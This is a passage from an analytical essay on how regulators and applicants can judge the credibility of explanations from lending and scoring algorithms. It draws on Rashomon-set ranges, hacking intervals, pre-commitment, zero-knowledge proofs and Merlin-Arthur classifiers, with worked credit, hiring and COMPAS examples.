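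A real lender could get round this by computing the regression on a different model from the one it uses, or on a convenient set of people. In the hiring example, a career break lowers an applicant's score by 25 points on average, but a manager who ran the regression only on applicants without a degree would find a reduction of 20. If the company had set a limit of 20, he would pass without changing any scores. The problem is again the choice of reference data, and the regulator can fix it by picking the people and running the regression herself. She needs only the model's scores for a representative sample, not its code.

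Once the regulator has those scores, she could test for discrimination directly if she knows who belongs to which group. The description is still useful for writing a rule that the lender can follow while training the model. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, separate the stage a rule applies to from the stage at which someone checks it, and a rule about descriptions allows a check after training but before anyone is refused a loan. Blattner and colleagues compare this with fining lenders for bad results. Fines come late, and a regulator who sees many defaults can't easily tell whether the lender was reckless or unlucky.

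The theory also assumes that the lender is indifferent to the gap. A lender that wanted to keep it could do so while appearing to comply. For example, a rule might require both groups to have the same average score, and the lender might approve anyone who scores at least 85. The lender could then give every majority applicant 88, half the minority applicants 96 and the other half 80. Both groups would average 88, but the lender would approve all of the majority and only half of the minority. A lender that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to do this. To stop a lender that wanted to keep the gap, the regulator would need a rule about approvals as well as scores.

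### Firms that prefer to stay opaque

The lender in that game can't avoid being described, but *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) examines what happens when a firm can decide how explainable its algorithm is. It defines explainability as how easily the firm's managers or a regulator can spot misconduct by the algorithm. This is a property of the technology the firm builds, so it covers more than whether the firm supplies a SHAP chart afterwards.

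The firm chooses its level of explainability $x$ and the probability $p$ that its algorithm does nothing wrong. It wants to minimise

$$C(x) + \Psi(x,p) + (1-p)\,m\,\eta(x)\,F$$

where $C(x)$ is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be, and $\Psi(x,p)$ is the cost of finding and fixing faults, which falls as explainability rises. The last term is the expected fine: the algorithm must do something wrong, the regulator must audit it (probability $m$), the audit must find the fault (probability $\eta(x)$), and the fine is $F$.

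Explainability helps the firm fix its algorithm, but it may also help the regulator catch the firm's violations. To compare these effects, suppose a bank faces a 50% chance of an audit and a £10 million fine. Achieving compliance $p$ costs the bank £3 million × $p^2$ with an opaque model and half as much with an explainable one. The table shows what the bank would do, excluding the cost of making the model explainable.

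| Model | Chance that an audit finds a fault | Compliance the bank chooses | Bank's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 30% | 25% | £1.31 million |
| Explainable, audits no better | 30% | 50% | £1.13 million |
| Explainable, audits better | 50% | 83% | £1.46 million |

If explainability doesn't help the auditor, the bank would pay up to about £190,000 for it. If it raises the auditor's success rate to 50%, the bank prefers the opaque model even when explainability is free, and would pay up to about £150,000 to obscure an explainable model. This is bad for the public because the explainable model would have been compliant 83% of the time instead of 25%.

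Lambin and Raizonville find that requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can make things better or worse. A regulator who sees an explainable algorithm expects the firm to be compliant and has less reason to audit it, which rewards the firm. But she may also audit it more because her audits are more likely to succeed, which they call "regulatory opportunism". The value of an extra audit to her depends on $(1-p)\,\eta$, the chance that there is a fault and that she finds it. In the example, this chance is 0.23 for the opaque model and 0.08 for the explainable one with better audits, so she would audit the bank with the explainable model less. If explainability had raised compliance only to 40%, the chance would have risen to 0.30, and she would have audited that bank more.

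An earlier version of *From Black Box to Glass Box* suggests either leaving firms alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability when opportunism is strong. The published version (2025) still warns that audits may "stimulate the proliferation of black box algorithms".

This is a serious objection to audits that depend on understanding how a model works. It is much weaker against the rules that Blattner and colleagues propose, because anyone with the model's scores can regress them on five features, however opaque the model is. Making the model more opaque would not help a bank evade that kind of check. The bank could still benefit from making its scores hard to obtain, for example by keeping poor records of past decisions or limiting outside queries, so a regulator would need a right to the scores as well as the description.

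### Explanations in a competitive market

Both models have a single lender and no prices, so neither covers how customers fare when a rule raises costs or changes what rival firms offer. In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) model two competing firms that explain their AI's decisions to a varied group of customers, and a policymaker who wants to maximise the welfare of everyone involved. They find that a mandate may be redundant, that requiring full transparency may leave both firms and consumers worse off, and that it may be impossible to guarantee fairness in explanations even when the law requires firms to provide them.

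These results describe what can happen under the model's assumptions, not what usually happens. They count mainly against requiring every firm to explain everything to every customer. A rule that requires a bank to answer one question from its regulator is much narrower, and could be worth having even if a general duty to explain is not.

### What is left of the ambiguity argument

Bordt and colleagues' argument depends on the provider picking the explanation. If the regulator picks the method, the features and the people to run it on, neither the bank's preference for a flattering explanation nor the lack of a uniquely correct one matters much. The manager's model can be accurately described in terms of degrees or career breaks, and the company should ask for the description in terms of career breaks because the disagreement is about them. The regulator's purpose determines which explanation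 to use, as a developer's purpose does in a cooperative setting.

The regulator has to know what the disagreement is, though. A description focused on sex may reveal nothing about age or disability, and in the hiring example a rule about the wrong feature did no good. The lender may know about a fault she hasn't thought of, but it has no reason to tell her.

The refused applicant gains less, because a rule about averages may make her bank's model fairer but doesn't explain her own refusal. Under the company's rule about career breaks, people with a break must average 50.5. A graduate with a break could score 60.5 and a non-graduate with a break 40.5, or both could score 50.5, and the description would be the same. The bank still chooses what to tell her about her refusal unless the regulator sets a rule for that too.

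## Which conclusions survive the provider's freedom to choose?

The applicant can rely on a conclusion without trusting the bank if every combination of model, explanation method and settings available to the bank leads to that conclusion. A dishonest bank would then have to give her the same conclusion as an honest one.

One applicant earns £30,000, has missed a payment and scored 30. The table shows how far the bank could move her attributions if it had only one choice to make.

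| What the bank may choose | Income | Missed payment | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's bandwidth | −40 to −30 | −30 to −20 | Both counted against her, and income counted more |
| Which accepted borrower SHAP compares her with | −40 to 0 | −30 to 0 | Neither counted in her favour, and together they cost her at least 30 points |

In the second row, the bank can make either fact look harmless, but not both. SHAP attributions must add up to the gap between her score and the other borrower's, and every accepted type of borrower in this example scores at least 60.

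### The range over all good models

The same approach works when the bank can choose the model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start with how much one model relies on a feature. To measure this for income, give each applicant the income of another applicant picked at random, leave everything else as it was, and see how much worse the model predicts:

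$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected error of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected error of } f}$$

A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that its error doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest value of this number, $m_-$, to the largest, $m_+$, among the models in the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)$, so that

$$m_- \le MR(f) \le m_+ \quad \text{for every good model } f$$

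If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and if the bottom is high, every good model in the class relies on it heavily, however the bank trained its model.

The bank described earlier could divide its model's weight between an applicant's income and the average income in her postcode. The ranges below use the same tolerance as before (0.025).

| Correlation between the features | Income alone | Postcode alone | Both scrambled together |
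|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 to 1.74 | 1.28 to 1.74 | 2.46 to 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 to 2.90 | 1.00 to 2.90 | 2.90 to 2.95 |

An examiner can sometimes draw a conclusion about a group of related features even when she can't draw one about each feature separately. If income and postcode have a correlation of 0.95, she can't tell which of them the bank's model uses. But she can be sure that it relies heavily on at least one, because scrambling both nearly triples the error of every good model.

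Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which swaps incomes only between people who match on the other features. It measures how much the model relies on information that the other features don't contain. At a correlation of 0.95, the range for income narrows to 1.00–1.10. A bank that wants to hide its reliance on income might prefer this version, since even a model that uses only income scores just 1.10.

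### Race, sex and recidivism scores

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its formula is secret. Fisher and colleagues used public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to find out how much COMPAS could depend on race and sex. They studied models that predict the COMPAS score itself (the version for violent crime), and counted a model as good if its error was at most about 10% above a reference model's.

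| Features scrambled together | Reference model | Range over good models | Range allowing for sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of priors and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the error of any good model by at most 56%, while scrambling the other three features raises it by at least 77%. The two ranges overlap slightly once you allow for sampling error, but Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex are probably not the dominant factors in the score. They needed no help from the company to reach this conclusion.

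The first range starts at 1, so the score might depend on race and sex moderately or not at all. The number of priors can also stand in for race, because police don't arrest people of different races in proportion to the crimes they commit. Even a score that relied only on age, priors and the charge could therefore treat Black defendants worse.

The lowest importance a feature has across good models can also show whether a provider needed that feature. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) suggests checking whether any good recidivism model avoids relying on race and gender. If one does, a provider can't claim that it needed those features for accuracy.

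### Hacking intervals

*A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (Coker, Rudin and King, 2018) develops a more general version of this idea for scientists, who also have many defensible ways to analyse their data. Its "hacking interval" is the range of results that reasonable analysts could get from the same data. Despite the name, using it doesn't imply that anyone is cheating. It bounds the results of biased and unbiased analysts alike, provided they stay within the permitted choices.

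One kind of hacking interval is computed from an explicit list of those choices. In one example, an analyst predicts an outcome by averaging the nearest few data points. Using the five nearest gives a prediction of 0.60, but varying the number from three to seven gives predictions between 0.57 and 0.70. The ranges for LIME's bandwidth in the first table are intervals of this kind.

The other kind, called a tethered interval, allows any model whose error $L$ is at most some limit $\theta$, and finds the smallest and largest value of whatever result $t$ the analyst cares about:

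$$\Bigl[\min_{f:\,L(f) \le \theta} t(f),\; \max_{f:\,L(f) \le \theta} t(f)\Bigr]$$

Some conclusions survive. Coker and colleagues describe a study by Noor-E-Alam and Rudin of whether smoking causes bone fractures in women. Analysts usually pair each smoker with a similar non-smoker, but they can do this in a huge number of ways. An optimization program searched for the pairing least favourable to the conclusion. Among pairings with at least 30 pairs in which only one woman had a fracture, the highest p-value it could find was 0.003. The result is therefore robust to the choice of pairing, though not to unmeasured differences between the women. On other datasets, the range of possible results was very wide.

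Coker and colleagues also found defendants whose COMPAS score lay outside the hacking interval, so no model the researchers considered reasonable would have given that score. They take this as evidence that COMPAS sometimes calculates scores incorrectly, but it may instead use information missing from their data.

Hacking intervals still require someone to justify the list of permitted choices or the limit on error, and that should not be a bank. A bank that penalizes poor postcodes would want the range to be as wide as possible. If it can get even one accurate model that ignores postcodes into the comparison, the conclusion that good models use postcodes no longer survives, even though the bank's own model could still penalize poor postcodes heavily.

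### Rankings that all good models share

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, apply the idea to attributions for individual cases. They conclude that a feature pushed the prediction up or down, or that one feature mattered more than another, only if this holds for every model in the Rashomon set. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unranked.

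Laberge and colleagues show why leaving features unranked when models disagree can be better than averaging their attributions. They trained five neural networks on invented data in which two features played exactly symmetrical roles. For one case, four networks gave the second feature the larger attribution and one gave it to the first. Averaging would wrongly rank the second feature higher, even though the network that disagreed was the second most accurate of the five. Laberge and colleagues instead leave the pair unranked and report only that both features mattered more than a third feature. Poiret and colleagues found that the explanations of combined models often agreed with each other more than those of single models did, but combining models can also hide a legitimate disagreement, as averaging would in this example.

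They then explained predicted house prices, using data on 1,446 sales. With 15 features, a single model makes 120 statements of these two kinds about each house. The share that survives falls as the tolerance for extra error rises. They chose a tolerance at a bend in the curve relating the two, so that the surviving statements would still hold if they allowed slightly more error. This tolerance was \$200, for houses worth \$50,000 to \$500,000.

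- The cheapest house sold for \$52,000, and the good models' predictions ranged from \$40,000 to \$83,000. Poor overall quality and a very small ground floor remained the most important reasons for the low price. The lack of a garage dropped out, because the models disagreed about whether it counted against the house.
- A house that sold for \$466,000 had predictions between \$350,000 and \$415,000. Every good model gave its high quality as the most important reason. Three other features also mattered, including its large garage, but the models disagreed about their order.

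Laberge and colleagues removed one feature from each strongly correlated pair, partly because they expected such pairs to cause disagreement. A bank's records contain many such pairs, so fewer conclusions would probably survive for a bank than survived in this study.

Their other example compares two defendants. A 22-year-old Black man with no priors, charged with a misdemeanour, had a COMPAS score of 6. A 54-year-old white man with three priors, charged with a felony, had a score of 3. In the best model, age and race both contributed to the younger man's higher score. Age remained the most important reason across all models with a loss within 2% of the best. The conclusion that race raised his score did not hold across all of them, since in some it slightly lowered the score.

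An accurate imitation of COMPAS can explain the gap between the two men without counting the younger man's race against him. COMPAS itself may still count it against him, because imitations that do so fit about as well. Laberge and colleagues also warn that their models used 7 features, while COMPAS uses 137.

### What the examiner needs

To calculate any of these ranges, an examiner needs a class of models, a tolerance, and data on real applicants that includes either the bank's scores or whether the applicants repaid. If she has the scores, she can study models that imitate the bank's, as in the COMPAS research. Repayment records let her work out what any accurate model must do, but she can apply this to the bank's model only if she has checked that it is accurate.

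The class of models is the hardest part. It doesn't have to include the bank's model, but Fisher and colleagues have to assume that it contains a good model that relies on the feature to the same extent. This assumption can easily be false. At a correlation of 0.5, the examiner in the two-feature example would conclude that every good model relies on income. Suppose the bank also records monthly spending, which has a correlation of 0.95 with income. Replacing income with spending would increase the model's error by exactly 0.025, which is within the tolerance. The bank's model would then be accurate without using income, and the examiner's conclusion would be wrong because she left out spending.

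To test what happens when the model class is wrong, Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended on two features along a curve, then calculated the range using only linear models. Their 95% intervals were reliable for moderate curves but not for the strongest ones. Larger samples generally made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong answer.

A calculation can also miss good models within the class. Langlade and colleagues argue that earlier methods of this kind tend to underestimate the Rashomon set because they replace the number of mistakes with a smoother measure that is easier to optimize. A conclusion may then seem to survive only because the method missed a model that contradicts it. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing measures of importance across a Rashomon set are unstable. Fisher and colleagues describe calculating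 model class reliance for neural networks as an open problem.

The ranges are most useful to outsiders who have only records of past decisions. An examiner who can query the bank's model doesn't need them, since she can scramble the incomes herself and measure the effect. Most applicants don't even have those records, but they may still learn something from what the bank chose to tell them.

### When an explanation hurts the provider

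Suppose a bank sends an explanation in which ethnicity counts against the applicant. A bank that could choose between explanations would have sent a less damaging one if it had one, so this explanation suggests that it didn't. For a similar reason, courts often give extra weight to statements that harm the people who make them.

How strongly an unclean explanation points to discrimination depends on whether the bank chose which explanation to send. If the bank could pick from five independent explanations and still found no clean one, that is overwhelming evidence of discrimination under the invented figures used earlier. But banks send many letters automatically. If half of all banks choose from five explanations and the other half send the first one they compute, an unclean explanation favours discrimination by only about 9 to 1, because nearly all the unclean explanations from fair models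 come from banks that didn't choose. This is still much stronger evidence than a clean explanation provides.

A damaging explanation can also distract from something worse. A bank might admit that postcode lowered the applicant's score by five points so that she doesn't ask about ethnicity. The admission is good evidence that postcode mattered, but not that nothing else did. The examiner also has to know the provider's interests. A bank suing the company that built its model might benefit from an explanation that makes the model look biased.

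### Comparing letters

A bank that chooses a separate explanation for each applicant risks contradicting itself. If its letters include the score and a full list of SHAP attributions, two applicants can check whether the bank compared them with the same people. Each can subtract the sum of the attributions from the score to get the average score in the reference data.

For example, suppose the bank compares women only with women and men only with men, so that sex gets an attribution of zero in every letter. A woman scored 30 and her attributions add up to −22, so the women in the reference data average 52. A man scored 40 and his add up to −20, so the men average 60. By comparing their letters, the two can tell that the bank used different reference data for men and women, and that women score 8 points lower on average. They can then ask the bank about the gap, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

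The bank can prevent this check by sending only the top few reasons, so a regulator who wants applicants to be able to run the check should require the full list. Even when the averages match, the reference data may differ.

The need to be consistent also limits selection. Suppose each of three settings independently gives a clean explanation to 30% of the people whom a discriminatory model refuses. If the bank can choose a setting separately for each person, it can send clean explanations to 66% of them. If it has to use one setting for everyone, it can reach only 30%. But consistency gives no protection against a setting that hides the fault from everyone, because a bank that always uses that setting will never contradict itself.

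### Reasons that the bank may have to defend later

When the bank tells an applicant that £45,000 would have been enough, she can reapply with £45,000. If the bank refuses her again, she has its earlier statement in writing. The second refusal doesn't prove that the statement was false, because the bank may have changed its model in the meantime. An examiner could settle the question if the bank had to keep a copy of every model it used.

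The prospect of having to defend a reason deters false reasons more than selective ones. If £45,000 really would have been enough, the bank can safely say so, even if the applicant would also have got the loan as a man. Having to defend a reason also encourages vagueness, since nobody can disprove "insufficient credit profile".

A regulator could deal with both problems by requiring a specific denial, such as "changing only your sex would not have changed this decision". The bank would then break the rule by leaving the matter out. Suppose it sends the denial to 10,000 applicants and it is false for 0.27% of them, or 27 people. That is the rate at which decisions changed in Le Merrer and Trédan's experiment when they replaced sex and marital status. An examiner who tested 1,000 of the letters at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one false denial. She could run the same test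 without the letters, but with them the bank has made a false statement to a particular person, who can complain about it.

### Repeated dealings

Bordt and colleagues themselves point out that a provider in a long exchange has a reason to explain honestly. That reason holds only if someone can test the explanations, though the recipient can leave the testing to another expert.

A provider has more to lose the longer it expects the relationship to last. Suppose a vendor makes a profit of £100,000 a year from a hospital and values each year's profit at 90% of the year before. If the contract would otherwise continue indefinitely, its future profits are worth £900,000, and hiding a fault that would cost £150,000 to fix is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the contract over it is below about 17%. If the contract has just one more year to run, the future profit is worth £90,000, and hiding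 the fault pays even if the hospital is certain to find out.

A single refused applicant has no such leverage over the bank, but its thousands of applicants together amount to a long-term partner if someone collects their experiences. If each misleading letter has a 0.1% chance of exposure, independently of the others, a bank that sends 5,000 of them has a 99% chance that at least one will be exposed. The bank will care only if other applicants or a regulator hear about it. They also have to regard a true but carefully selected explanation as misleading, or the bank's reputation will suffer only when it lies.

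A regulator who deals with the same bank for years can use its record to estimate how strongly a clean explanation indicates a fair model. Suppose she has tested the decisions of 20 of the bank's models and found that ten of the models discriminated. If nine of the ten fair models and nine of the ten discriminatory ones came with clean explanations, her best estimate of the likelihood ratio is 1, and she should ignore the bank's next clean explanation. If only two of the discriminatory ones did, the estimate is 4.5. Both estimates are rough because she has only ten models of each kind. The bank could also build a good record on models that nobody would have challenged, then use it to shield the model that matters most from scrutiny.

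## Can fixing the choices in advance make explanations credible?

If an examiner can't rule out any of the bank's choices, she can rely only on conclusions that hold under all of them. She can conclude more if the bank commits, which means fixing the model, method or settings before seeing which choice gives the favourable explanation.

In the earlier invented example, a clean explanation multiplies the odds that a model is fair by 3 if the bank had one attempt, but by only 1.03 if it picked from ten. The applicant might receive the same chart in both cases, so the explanation is stronger evidence of fairness if the bank can prove it had no alternatives.

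Fair banks have more to gain from committing to their choices in advance, since their models are more likely to yield a clean explanation. But a fair bank that commits also has a 10% chance of getting an unclean one, which would count heavily against it. Some fair banks might prefer not to commit unless the examiner treats a refusal as a bad sign.

### The example of clinical trials

Medical researchers usually measure many outcomes in a trial. If they choose the main one after seeing the data, they can pick whichever makes the treatment look best. A trial register requires them to name the main outcome in advance.

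Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

None of the earlier trials were registered before publication and all the later ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to show. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't call the link causal. The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main one. Without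 registration, researchers could have presented those benefits as their main results.

Still, 8% is low even for big trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Part of the fall may therefore reflect which treatments the institute chose to test.

Announcing an explanation method in advance still lets a bank choose its model, and a model can appear fair under that method without being fair. A trial register likewise fixes what researchers will measure but lets them choose the drug. That does little harm when the outcome is survival, because a drug can't prolong lives without working. A bank's choice of model therefore needs more attention than a researcher's choice of drug in such a trial.

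### Who could fix each choice?

The explanation method is the easiest choice to take away from the bank. A regulator can require all lenders to use the same method, much as she could set the questions that a description of the model must answer. The two sides can also agree on a method, as in Yadav and colleagues' *XAudit* framework, where the auditor and the model's owner do so before the audit begins.

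The regulator can fix the settings at the same time by publishing a list of defaults, including the software version and the number of made-up applicants.

Because the applicants change every year, the reference data must be defined by a rule, such as "everyone who applied in the previous calendar year." If the bank writes the rule itself, it should do so before that year begins. Otherwise, it could try several rules on the same people and keep the one that gives the most flattering explanations.

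The model is the hardest choice to fix in advance, since the bank has to build it. The bank can deposit a copy with a regulator before it takes any applications. It should also announce when it will retrain the model, so that it can't retrain whenever the explanations start to look bad. The regulator's register should allow only one current model for each type of loan. Otherwise a bank could deposit ten models and point to whichever suited it.

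### Why the order matters

Committing to one explanation method doesn't make a bank's explanations credible if the bank chooses both the method and the model. If it commits after training the model, it could already have tried ten methods in private before choosing one. If it commits before training, it can train ten equally accurate models and keep one whose explanations raise no concerns.

It helps if someone else makes the later choice. For example, the bank could deposit its model before the examiner draws an explanation method at random from a published list. The bank could then only look for a model that appears fair under as many of the listed methods as possible. The table uses the invented rates from earlier (90% for fair models and 30% for discriminatory ones) and assumes that each combination of model and method gives an independent result.

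| Procedure | Fair bank shows a clean explanation | Discriminatory bank shows a clean explanation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank trains one model, then picks from ten methods | nearly 100% | 97% | 1.03 |
| Bank announces one method, then picks from ten models | nearly 100% | 97% | 1.03 |
| Bank picks from ten models, then examiner draws one of 5 methods | nearly 100% | 62% | 1.6 |
| Bank picks from ten models, then examiner draws one of 20 methods | 99% | 46% | 2.1 |
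| Bank fixes one method and trains one model | 90% | 30% | 3 |

A long list of explanation methods is safer than a short one. A bank that trained 1,000 discriminatory models would have a 91% chance of finding one that looked clean under all five methods, but almost no chance if there were 20. In practice the methods on a long list would overlap, so the gain would be smaller. A bank could also train a model specifically to look clean, which would be more efficient than trying models at random.

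In the last row, the bank must fix its whole training recipe in advance, including the data, the type of model and the random seed. Few banks would accept this, since developers normally try many models to find an accurate one. A more realistic version would let the bank compare models on accuracy but forbid it from computing any explanations, though an outsider would find it very hard to check whether the bank had complied.

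### Proving that the bank kept its commitment

A bank may want to keep its model secret even from the examiner, who then can't tell whether the bank still uses the model it committed to. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with two cryptographic tools. In a cryptographic commitment, the bank publishes a short string computed from its model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the bank can't later find different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank convince the examiner that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it.

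The system works like this:

1. The bank publishes commitments to its model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's general layout is public.
2. An applicant sends her details and a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two numbers and uses the sum to generate LIME's made-up applicants.
4. The bank sends her its prediction, a LIME explanation, and a proof that it computed both correctly with the committed model.
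5. Her computer checks the proof.

Neither side controls the sum of the two numbers, so the bank can't rerun LIME until postcode looks unimportant.

Proving every step of LIME's regression would be slow, so the proof shows only that the answer is good enough. Let $l(w)$ be the error that LIME tries to minimise, including its penalty for length, and $w^*$ the best possible weights. A standard technique, called duality, gives a number $g$ that the error can never fall below. Then

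$$l(w) - l(w^*) \;\le\; l(w) - g \;\le\; \epsilon$$

For example, if the bank's weights have an error of 5.02 and $g$ is 5.00, no other weights could reduce the error by more than 0.02. The applicant's computer can confirm this without solving the regression.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard income and credit datasets. For small neural networks, a 64-processor server took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. At that rate, a bank that refused 1,000 people a day would need about 25 hours of server time, which it could easily afford. To reduce the computation, they used 300 made-up applicants instead of LIME's default 5,000, which would make the random variation in the coefficients about four times as large. The bank couldn't exploit this variation, but the applicant would get a less reliable explanation.

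LIME also reveals little about an applicant far from the threshold, because the model rejects all the made-up applicants similar to her too. A variant called BorderLIME first finds a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains that case instead. Proofs for BorderLIME took nearly five minutes.

The models were tiny, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six trees. That may be enough for a loan model with 20 features, but the computation needed for the proofs rises steeply with model size. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the four AI vendors it studied offers such proofs, and that the proofs take too much computation to be feasible for the largest models.

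A valid proof shows the applicant that the bank used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and that it ran LIME as stated. It doesn't show how the bank chose the model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a biased model to give innocuous explanations by penalising unwelcome ones. They say that preventing this would require a proof of how the bank trained the model.

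*ZKBoost* (2026) develops proofs of this kind for XGBoost, a popular type of boosted tree. Under its definition, a valid proof shows that the owner knows a dataset from which the stated training algorithm produces the model. Even with such a proof, the bank could have trained 100 models on slightly different data and kept one. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it is an open question which claims about training are both useful and feasible to prove, given the randomness in modern methods.

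The bank also chooses LIME's settings unless a regulator does. It can commit to settings without publishing them, and it can pick ones that hide a fault from everyone. Even with sensible settings, a correctly computed explanation may reveal little about a complicated model unless the bank also guarantees the range of inputs over which the explanation holds.

A LIME explanation may therefore be the wrong thing to prove in a dispute about discrimination. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work that uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify the fairness of secret models. A bank could answer the question directly, without revealing its model, by proving the gap in its approval rates between groups on a set of applicants that the regulator chose.

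### A hostile second explainer

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, limit selection by adding an opponent. Their system has three programs. Arthur makes the decision from only a few features of each case. Merlin picks features to help Arthur decide correctly, while Morgana picks features from the same case to make Arthur decide wrongly. Arthur isn't told which of them sent the features, and can answer "Don't know!"

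To see why Morgana is useful, suppose a bank wants to lend only to men. Every applicant has a low income, which counts against them, and a long time at the same address, which counts in their favour. Merlin could show Arthur each woman's income and each man's time at the address. Arthur would learn to refuse applicants when he sees a low income and accept them when he sees a long time at the address. He would then make every decision the bank wanted, without any explanation mentioning sex.

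Morgana can defeat this scheme by showing Arthur a man's income, which makes Arthur refuse someone the bank wanted to accept. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "Don't know!" to both features. Merlin then has to reveal the applicant's sex, or Arthur can't make the decisions.

Wäldchen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about precision. The precision of a feature, like that of an anchor, is the share of people it covers who get the same decision. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the rate at which Arthur fails to decide correctly on Merlin's features, and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana gets him to decide wrongly, each measured in whichever of the two classes (acceptances or refusals) has the higher rate. If the classes are the same size, the average precision of Merlin's features is at least

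$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{r\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + r\,\epsilon_s}, \qquad r = \frac{\kappa}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how good Morgana is at finding persuasive features compared with Merlin, and $\kappa$ measures an awkward kind of correlation in the data. If both error rates are 5% and $r$ is 1, the average precision is at least 90%. If $r$ is 6, the guarantee falls to 71%, and if $r$ is 20, to 44%, which is worse than a coin toss.

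The correlation matters because it can prevent Morgana from exploiting uninformative features. Suppose there are six kinds of late payment. Six refused applicants have a different kind each, and one accepted applicant has all six. Each kind appears once among the refused and once among the accepted, so its precision is only 50%. But Morgana can use late payments to fool Arthur about just one applicant. Here $\kappa$ is 6. Wäldchen and colleagues cannot confirm that $\kappa$ is small in a real dataset, though they suspect that Merlin would find it hard to exploit a large one. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on their framework, keeps the assumption that $\kappa$ is limited.

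The other number depends on who runs Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use her own Morgana to test a company's hiring software, but this works only if her Morgana is about as powerful as the company's Merlin. That is realistic for small tables, since there are only 3,432 ways to pick seven features out of 14 and the auditor's program could try them all.

They also tested whether a provider could cheat. They trained the system on census records to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature per person, and penalised Merlin when that feature was sex.

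| Does training punish Arthur for mistakes caused by Morgana? | Penalty for showing sex | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | moderate | Merlin hides sex by showing education for men and working hours for women |
| Yes | moderate | Merlin shows sex despite the penalty |
| Yes | high | Merlin hides sex, but accuracy falls to 45%, close to chance |

With Morgana in place, the system couldn't both discriminate and hide it. But that was after the researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the records, because both are closely tied to sex. When they left those features in, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex. Someone still has to judge whether a feature such as "husband" is an acceptable reason for a decision.

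This approach also can't explain a model that a bank already uses. The bank would have to replace that model with one that bases its decisions on a few disclosed features, which is itself a commitment about the kind of model the bank may use.

### Models that anyone can read

A bank could go further and publish a model simple enough to need no separate explanation, such as a table of points. Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. With the table, the applicant could add up her own score, and the bank couldn't quietly use a different model, because people's scores would stop matching the table. The bank would also gain nothing by picking a flattering explanation method or reference group, since she could make any comparison she liked.

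The bank would still choose which table to publish, and among the scoring systems that Langlade and colleagues studied, almost equally accurate ones could treat women and men very differently. But publishing the table makes this choice much easier to challenge. If the bank filled it with innocent-looking features that stand in for ethnicity, a charity with records of real applicants could run those records through the table and compare groups, without asking the bank for access. If the charity also had repayment records, it could look for an equally accurate table with a smaller gap between groups.

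The bank could also commit to a rule for choosing among accurate models before it trains any. For example, it could promise to use whichever model has the smallest gap in approval rates among those within 1% of the best accuracy. This would let it choose a model that treats people better, but would prevent it from choosing one because its explanation looks better. An examiner could check the result most easily for short tables, because exact search programs can find the best one. She would also need to check which features and kinds of model the bank agreed to consider, since a narrow list could exclude the fairer models.
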